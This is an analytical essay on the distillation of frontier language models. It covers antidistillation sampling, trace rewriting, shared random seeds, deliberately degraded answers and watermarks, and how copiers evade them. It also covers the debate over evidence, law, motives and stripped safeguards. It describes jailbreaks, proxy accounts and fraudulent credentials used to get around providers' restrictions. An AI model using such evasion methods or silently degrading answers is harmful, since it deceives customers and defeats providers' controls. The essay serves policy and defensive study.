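This is a serious challenge to summarising. The gap between 80.4% and 71.8% in Anthropic's test might narrow or disappear if the copier trained both students further. A rough demonstration may be enough to get a student started, and reinforcement learning could then provide the remaining improvement. The copier would have to supply the computing power and graded tasks for this. Hiding the trace could therefore still make copying slower and more expensive, though it is less certain that the finished copy would be weaker.

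### Changing the words a student learns from

A provider can also show customers a reasoning trace that is readable but bad for training. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a small extra model that rewrites the wording and structure of each trace. The method relies on the fact that people read for meaning, while fine-tuning changes a student model most at the tokens to which it had assigned low probability.

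Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, acts earlier, while the model is still choosing its words. The provider runs a small stand-in for the copier's student. For each possible next token, it estimates how much worse the stand-in would perform if it trained on that token. It then makes the more harmful tokens more likely. In simplified form, a token with probability *p* and estimated harm *h* gets a new weight of

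p × e^(λh)

The provider rescales the weights so that they add up to 100%. The setting λ controls the strength of the defence, and at zero the model answers normally. The table uses invented numbers for a model that is about to answer 12 × 4:

| Next token | Estimated harm | Normal probability (λ = 0) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | 0 | 90% | 80% | 59% |
| forty-eight | 1 | 8% | 12% | 14% |
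| 46 | 3 | 2% | 8% | 26% |

Replacing "48" with "forty-eight" would not harm a customer. But the token that most damages the student model is also the wrong answer, and its probability rises from 2% to 26%.

Making answers less useful to copiers also makes them less useful to customers. In tests on school mathematics, Libon and colleagues found that the copier's model lost about 40% of its accuracy while the provider's lost about 20%. Few customers would accept a loss of that size. A provider could limit the damage by altering answers only for suspected copiers, but then the defence would depend on identifying them correctly.

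### Testing the defence against a better copier

Savani and colleagues tested their method against a copier who asked each question once and trained a student model on the answers as received. Libon and colleagues at ETH Zurich repeated the test with the same models and 5,231 questions, but allowed the copier to do more. The altered answers often contained repetitive passages, and removing these before training raised the student's accuracy significantly. The copier needed no extra requests or knowledge of the defence to do this.

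The copier also did better when it asked again after a bad answer. The team also varied whether the copier could write the opening words of the model's answer, a feature called prefill that some APIs offer. Anthropic removed prefill starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Libon and colleagues conclude that small changes like these can reverse the conclusion about whether a defence works. They also cite Allouah and others (2026), who found such defences much less effective against a student that gives more weight to the most useful traces.

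The October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues varied the attack as well. It tested antidistillation sampling alongside DOGe, which retrains the teacher to give answers that are worse for training, and Trace Rewriting, which changes traces after the model writes them. For each attack and defence, the team trained one student on normal answers and another on altered answers to the same questions, so any difference between the two students came from the alteration.

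The same defence did more damage to some attacks than to others. This is a problem for a provider, which doesn't know how a copier will train its student. The choice of attack can matter as much as a moderately successful defence. Without any defence, QEDKS beat SeqKD by almost six points on the models used here. If a defence lowered a QEDKS student's score by five points, that student would still do slightly better than a SeqKD student trained with no defence in place.

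Some providers already alter what copiers might collect. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which showed that the API silently added fake tools to the instructions in some sessions. A copier who trained a model on those sessions might teach it about tools that don't exist.

Liu and colleagues also tested marking answers so that the provider can later recognise a student trained on them. The mark alone doesn't make copying harder, but when a copier rewrote the answers to weaken it, the student could lose some ability and become less like the teacher. A mark that survives might also help a provider prove that copying took place.

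### Subtly wrong answers for suspects

The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends that American AI companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts, to reduce what the copier gains from them. A copier that sees it has been blocked knows to switch to another account, but it might not notice a subtle change. It would then keep paying for answers that damage its own model, and would have to check everything it had collected.

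Copiers may check answers for alterations anyway. According to the same advisory, Chinese companies have "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect such countermeasures. A copier could compare a suspicious answer with one from another account or another company's model, or run the code to see whether it works. It would be hard to make an alteration that passes these checks and still does much harm to a student model.

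The greater objection is that the same alteration could mislead honest customers. If a detector wrongly flagged the contract company, its lawyers might receive a summary that left out a termination clause. They would see no error message and have no ban to appeal, so they might rely on the summary in a negotiation and lose a client as a result. That would be worse than a mistaken block, which would deny them one answer.

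The size of this risk depends on the detector's accuracy. Even if it wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of a million honest accounts, several hundred businesses could get degraded answers without knowing it. If only a quarter of the flagged accounts belonged to copiers, three honest businesses would be affected for every copier flagged.

A provider could give customers it suspects of copying shorter summaries of the reasoning or plainer wording, while keeping the answer correct. This would hinder a copier less than deliberately introducing errors into facts, calculations or code, but the provider could defend it to a customer who found out. Deliberate errors would be much harder to defend, especially in answers about medicine or safety.

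### The same random numbers for every account

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to hinder copiers without making any individual answer worse. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed, so the same prompt and seed produce the same answer. Normally each request gets a fresh seed, so a copier who sends one prompt from 50 accounts collects 50 different answers.

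In the simplest version of the proposal, the seed depends only on how many requests an account has made. Every account's first request uses the same secret seed, every second request uses another, and so on. Suppose three accounts each ask three times for an arithmetic problem:

| Account | First request | Second request | Third request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | A problem about pizzas | A problem about buses | A problem about gardens |
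| B | The same problem about pizzas | The same problem about buses | The same problem about gardens |
| C | The same problem about pizzas | The same problem about buses | The same problem about gardens |

Each customer gets three varied problems, drawn with the same probabilities as before. A copier who controls all three accounts pays for nine problems but gets only three different ones.

Real customers send different prompts, so the full version first groups requests with similar meanings. The seed then depends on the group and on how many requests the account has made in it. For example, two accounts' first questions about fractions share a seed.

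### Why extra accounts stop helping

Suppose a copier has *K* accounts and sends *T* requests from each. The student's training minimises its average error over all *KT* answers. In the simplest version, each of the *T* different answers appears *K* times, and repeating every answer equally often leaves the average unchanged:

average over KT answers = average over T different answers

The copier also needs the student to do well on answers it hasn't seen. The difference between its error on the training answers and its error on new ones is called the generalisation gap. With *n* independent answers, Diao and colleagues use a standard result to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is no larger than

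2R(n) + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here *B* is the largest possible error on one answer, and *R*(*n*) measures how easily the student could fit random noise in *n* examples. For many kinds of model, *R*(*n*) shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so the whole bound does too. Normally *n* is *KT*, but with linked seeds it is only *T*, which makes the bound larger by a factor of √*K*.

If 50 accounts each sent 1,000 requests, 1/√*n* would be 0.0045 with independent answers and 0.0316 with linked ones, which is √50, or about 7.1, times as large. To get down to 0.0045 with linked answers, the copier would have to send 50,000 requests from each account, since opening more accounts wouldn't help.

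This is a limit on how large the gap can be, so a real student's accuracy may fall by less than a factor of seven. Diao and colleagues argue that such bounds are usually tight up to a constant. In one experiment, they spread requests for images over 50 simulated accounts and trained a small image model on the results. In another, they trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and code from a much larger Qwen model. In both experiments, the students did worse with linked randomness, while individual users' answers kept their quality.

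### Making small quotas matter again

Linked randomness addresses the main weakness of per-account caps. At 25,000 answers per account, a copier with 520 of Anthropic's entry-level accounts could collect the 13 million answers of MiniMax's campaign within a month. Under the simplest version of linked seeds, only 25,000 of them would be distinct. To collect 13 million distinct answers, the copier would have to send every request from a single account, which would take more than 43 years at the entry-level quota.

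On Anthropic's Scale tier, it could still take only nine days. Providers would therefore have to check large customers carefully before raising their limits. There are far fewer large customers than small ones, so reviewing each application is more practical.

The protection is weaker when the prompts cover many subjects. If they fall into *M* buckets, the accounts can draw at most *M* × *T* different seeds. With 520 accounts and 10 buckets, the number of independent answers could fall from 13 million to 250,000, and the bound would be about seven times larger. With at least 520 buckets, a copier could in principle give each account its own subject and keep all 13 million independent answers. Diao and colleagues accept that the effect depends on the range of questions in a task. They designed the method for copiers who want a specific skill, but the copiers in the largest campaigns wanted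 several.

Different prompts also produce different answers even when they share a seed, so a student can still learn something from both a question about triangles and one about circles. The proof for varied prompts assumes that similar prompts with the same seed get similar answers. This may not always be true of language models, because one different word early in an answer can change the rest of it. A copier who asked each of the 59,029 questions behind s1 once would probably lose less than one who asked a few hundred questions many times.

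The promise that honest users lose nothing depends on each user having one account and seeing only their own answers. If 30 students sent the same essay prompt from separate accounts, each as their first request of that kind, they would all receive the same essay. Their teacher might reasonably suspect them of copying each other. A company that used several accounts to collect varied suggestions would also get repeats.

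A provider could fix this for the company by treating its accounts as one customer with a shared quota. The company would then get varied answers from all its accounts. A copier could get the same arrangement only by admitting that its accounts belonged together, and the shared quota would then limit its whole campaign.

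## Doubts about policing copying at all

Identity checks, low starting limits and rules on reasoning traces cause trouble for customers who aren't copying, and copiers keep finding ways around them. Some researchers doubt that preventing copying is worth this trouble, mainly because copied answers may explain little of Chinese companies' progress. Critics also question the evidence, the law and the American companies' motives.

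### How much copied answers contribute

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the accused companies' development. They inferred this from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns and did not measure how much any model had improved.

Nathan Lambert, who has helped build the open Olmo models, drew a different conclusion from the figures Anthropic published in February. Writing in Interconnects the next day, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Lambert thought this could improve the later stages of training, but would not call it "a crucial factor". Lambert expected DeepSeek's much smaller collection to have a negligible effect on its next model, and thought it was probably the work of a small team, unknown to many of their colleagues. Lambert also noted that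 a stronger model's answers sometimes make a student worse, so a copier still has to work out how to use them.

In a later post, natolambert argued that copying is becoming less important as reinforcement learning contributes more of a model's ability. Copying is still very useful when a company enters a new field, such as research-level physics. But the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and a smaller one may work better. If that smaller model is open, blocking access to Claude or GPT won't stop anyone from training on its outputs.

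Others have reached similar conclusions. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge accepts that answers from leading models are an efficient way to get a student model reasoning, but thinks that losing them would not greatly hamper Chinese companies. Toner, who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that public information doesn't show how much distillation contributes, but that it is unlikely to be the main factor.

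The investor Kevin Xu expects the loss of access to be a temporary setback. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that it would hurt independent companies most, because large ones such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data. Xu has also suggested that companies relying on copying may never learn the techniques they need to take the lead. If so, cutting them off could make them stronger competitors in the long run.

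The best reply to these estimates is that the campaigns have grown. At Lambert's assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, about ten times Lambert's February figure. Still, scale alone is weak evidence of importance when access is this cheap, because a company that trains large models could sensibly spend a few million dollars on answers that helped only a little.

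The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. Buying the model answers can't have added much to that cost. Ten billion output tokens at $10 per million would cost $100,000, less than 2% of the published figure. The agencies presumably mean the research that DeepSeek avoided, which is much harder to price. Most of the American models they say DeepSeek copied came out after the first version of R1, so they can't explain that version's success.

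The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to tell whether a particular model was copied. After US officials accused Moonshot in July of copying Claude Fable 5, the Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. According to Shen, Xian joked that the company must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". Fable 5 had first appeared on 9 June, although it was unavailable for most of that month. Moonshot could also have added some of Fable's answers to K3's training data in the last weeks of training. The short window makes it unlikely that Fable contributed much to K3 but doesn't rule out a small contribution, and Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect.

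Progress on benchmarks doesn't settle the question either. SCSP, a think tank that wants stronger protection against copying, compares American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026).

| Date | American lead, in index points |
| --- | --- |
| September 2023 | 26 |
| January 2025 | 3 |
| November 2025 | 9 |
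| Mid-2026 (Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3) | 5 |

The gap had nearly closed by January 2025, only a few months after the earliest copying the agencies describe. It then widened during 2025, when the agencies say more companies were copying. This fits poorly with the claim that copying is the core of Chinese development, but nobody knows how wide the gap would have been without copying. SCSP itself cautions that the figures can't distinguish Chinese companies' own progress from gains due to distillation.

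A provider could measure how much access to its closed model adds by training the same open model twice, once on the closed model's answers and once on an open model's answers, and comparing the results. Both runs would use equal computing power and the same reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's new defences provide a rougher test, since the company says they have sharply reduced the data copiers collect. In a December podcast, Lambert (2026, *Interconnects*) put the best Chinese open models four to six months behind the best closed ones. If those models depend mainly on copying, the gap should grow over the next few releases. If it doesn't, the sceptics are probably right, unless the copiers have large stocks of old answers or have found other models to copy.

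### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Few of these sceptics deny that copying happens. Toner told the Senate that there is "strong evidence" of it. The sceptics question how much each company copied and who was responsible, because providers base their accusations on private logs and have a commercial interest in the outcome. Even SCSP describes Anthropic's counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

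Outsiders can check a few pieces of evidence. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on text that Claude wrote. But people publish such text online and sell it, so a model could learn the name even if its developer never opened a fraudulent account. ASIS reports that a US House committee found open-source "relay" tools that intercept and reroute requests to American models. The tools are evidence of how people in China get access, but not of what they do with the answers.

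Providers have good reasons to keep their evidence of copying campaigns private. If they published the signals they used to detect a campaign, the copier would know what to change, and the logs contain other people's conversations. Several companies have described similar campaigns, and the US government says it has information of its own. But the companies share information with one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent reports would be.

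The US government can put a company on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, without full proof. According to Just Security, it can do so if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company is acting against US security interests. That standard may justify a precaution, but outsiders can't tell from a listing how much copying took place.

An independent auditor could check the counts under a confidentiality agreement. The provider would mix the accused accounts with other heavy users and remove the names. If the auditor picked out the same accounts as the provider, the counts would deserve more trust. Identifying the company behind the accounts would take other evidence. A memo from its managers would be much stronger evidence than another count of suspicious requests, and Toner recommends that the FBI and intelligence agencies look for emails,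 messages and memos that set out plans for copying.

### Small developers, researchers and excluded customers

Toner warned that many measures companies might take against copying would also flag legitimate users. Large customers can ask an account manager for help, but a student or a two-person company may have nobody to call.

Suppose a university team wants to measure how often a model gives dangerous advice. Because the answers vary, it sends each of 10,000 prompts ten times, and each answer is 2,000 tokens long. The 200 million output tokens would cost $2,000 at Claude Sonnet 5.5's price, which is four months of Anthropic's entry-level quota. The repeated prompts could also set off a detector, as benchmark runs do.

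Bans on training with a model's outputs affect small developers more than quotas do. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes distillation as widely used in the later stages of training this year's leading models. Large companies can distil their own models, but small ones need someone else's. Toner says people largely accept academic distillation as long as the result won't compete commercially. The providers' terms are less clear about work that falls between academic research and commercial competition.

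Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, which Lambert published in May, describes how hard it can be to decide what counts as distillation. A developer might use GPT to write training examples for a small model that turns PDF files into clean text. That small model then prepares a large amount of data, on which the developer trains a third model from scratch. Lambert asks whether the third model counts as distilled from GPT. Providers have rarely enforced their terms in such cases, but a small developer can't be sure they never will.

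The bans can also push Western developers towards Chinese models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines used answers from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to start fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. It could do this lawfully because Kimi is open, whereas the terms for GPT and Claude forbid the equivalent use. If Kimi did learn from Claude, Thinking Machines may have got some of Claude's skills through Kimi because it couldn't get them directly.

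Lambert is more worried that new laws against distillation could make it legally risky for Americans to use Chinese open models. Academics and small companies depend on these models, and Lambert thinks it would take at least six months to build replacements and get people using them. Chinese companies would probably keep copying despite the laws.

Better enforcement would harm customers in excluded countries in a different way, by cutting off the resellers they rely on. Anthropic also excludes these countries for reasons other than copying, so showing that these customers weren't distilling its models wouldn't by itself restore their access.

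Supporters of checks reply that providers can limit them to the customers who pose the greatest risk. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, propose "lightweight" identity verification, mainly for heavy users and business accounts, and compare it to banks' anti-money-laundering checks. This would spare most students, though perhaps not the university team.

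Providers could show how heavy the burden is by publishing how many customers abandon an identity check, how many bans they reverse on appeal, and how many of those customers are researchers or small companies. If they also reported how much copying each measure stopped, outsiders could judge whether it justified the burden.

### What contract and copyright law protect

Several of the experts Shen quoted objected to the word "theft" because a model's output isn't copyrighted. US copyright protects works by human authors, so a provider will struggle to claim it for text that a model wrote.

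A contract gives the provider a clearer claim, because a copier who accepts its terms and ignores them is in breach. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and a company that buys transcripts of other people's conversations may never have accepted the provider's terms. An American judgment would also be hard to enforce in China. Anthropic had not announced any lawsuits against the three companies when it accused them in February, according to *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

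Trade-secret law might cover some copying. Toner suggests that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data could count as acquiring a secret by improper means. Just Security describes whether model outputs qualify as trade secrets as a novel question. A model's ordinary answers look like weak candidates, because the provider sells them to anyone who pays. A hidden reasoning trace is a better candidate, since the provider takes steps to keep it secret.

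According to Just Security, the US law against unauthorised computer access may fit better because copiers used false credentials to get around restrictions, but prosecutors are unlikely to be able to reach people in China under either law. Wildeford and Bearman suggest that providers instead sue the proxy services, some of which the courts may be able to reach.

The law therefore seems firmer on how copiers get access than on what they do with the answers. Lambert wants the debate to make the same distinction, and proposes calling the Chinese companies' conduct "jailbreaking or abuse" so that it doesn't discredit distillation in general. Congress may go further. On 22 April 2026, a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says would create a public list of companies responsible for model extraction and authorise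 sanctions against them. The legal status of copied answers will remain uncertain until Congress passes such a law or a court rules on a real case.

### Companies that trained on other people's work

Anthropic's February accusations drew a lot of mockery. In September 2025, the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books in bulk from pirate libraries. Elon Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Musk's own company, xAI, is open to the same charge, since he answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked in court whether it had distilled OpenAI's technology.

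China's Ministry of Commerce has also accused the United States of a double standard. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report the ministry's view that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use and that Washington wants to suppress competition. Their newspaper, Global Times, is state-run, but the concern about competition isn't only Chinese. Lambert fears that the campaign against distillation will lead to regulatory capture, in which rules protect the large companies that lobbied for them.

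Just Security replies that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around explicit restrictions, and that American courts can hold American companies responsible for infringing copyright. The authors' settlement supports the second point. The first is less persuasive, because downloading pirated books isn't an innocent way to collect data either. But Just Security's case doesn't depend on the American companies' innocence, because it argues that the government has its own security reasons to act.

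Measures against copying can also affect competition among the American companies. Toner reports that their lawyers advise them to limit what they share about copiers, in case regulators see it as collusion. Toner wants the Justice Department to make clear that the companies may cooperate on defence. Such guidance could let them share signs of fraud without allowing them to agree on prices or on which competitors to exclude.

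OpenAI's position is less clear. It has pressed the government to address copying, but its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July that technology could solve the problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). Whether providers sell training rights would be one test of their motives. A provider that licensed its answers to identified competitors at a reasonable price would probably be concerned mainly with fraud and lost revenue. The critics would have a stronger case if it refused to license them to anyone who might compete with it.

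### Copies without safeguards

The strongest reason for policing copying is that a company can copy a model's abilities without copying its safeguards. If it then publishes the copy's weights, anyone can run the copy without the original provider's monitoring. This reason doesn't depend on the providers' profits.

The White House made this argument in a memorandum of 23 April 2026, which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent to the heads of government departments. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, it describes campaigns, mainly from China, that use proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract abilities from American models. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that the memorandum concedes the copies don't match the originals' full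 abilities but warns that copiers can strip out security protocols. Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reports that the government promised to promote information sharing and help companies detect copying. The government left penalties for later discussion.

Wildeford and Bearman add that unsafe copies could weaken safety at American companies too. Some developers decide whether to release a model by asking how much danger it adds to what is already available. If a Chinese model without safeguards can already help someone plan an attack, an American company can argue that releasing a similar one adds little danger. Just Security also raises concerns about military use, citing dozens of Chinese army contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models.

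But people can remove the safeguards from any open model with further training, whether or not its developer copied anyone. Copying makes this worse only to the extent that it makes the open model more capable, so this argument also depends on how much copied answers contribute to its capability, which Wildeford and Bearman themselves call "unclear and disputed".

GLM-5.3, a recent model from Z.ai, one of the Chinese companies the agencies accuse of copying, shows why the question matters. In October, Lambert wrote that it had reached the level of hacking ability that led Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos in April. More than a month after its release, Lambert saw little public evidence of the disaster some people had predicted. After a wave of serious software vulnerabilities later that month, Lambert largely stood by this view but was "nervous about it". Epoch AI had meanwhile used GLM-5.3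 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox.

Nobody outside Z.ai knows how much of this ability came from American models, though the company reportedly gave up on copying Claude Fable's security skills. The experiment with two students could help answer this if testers also measured how well each one hacks and how often it refuses dangerous requests. If the student trained on a closed model's answers were no better at hacking than the one trained on an open model's, blocking access would do little to prevent this kind of harm.
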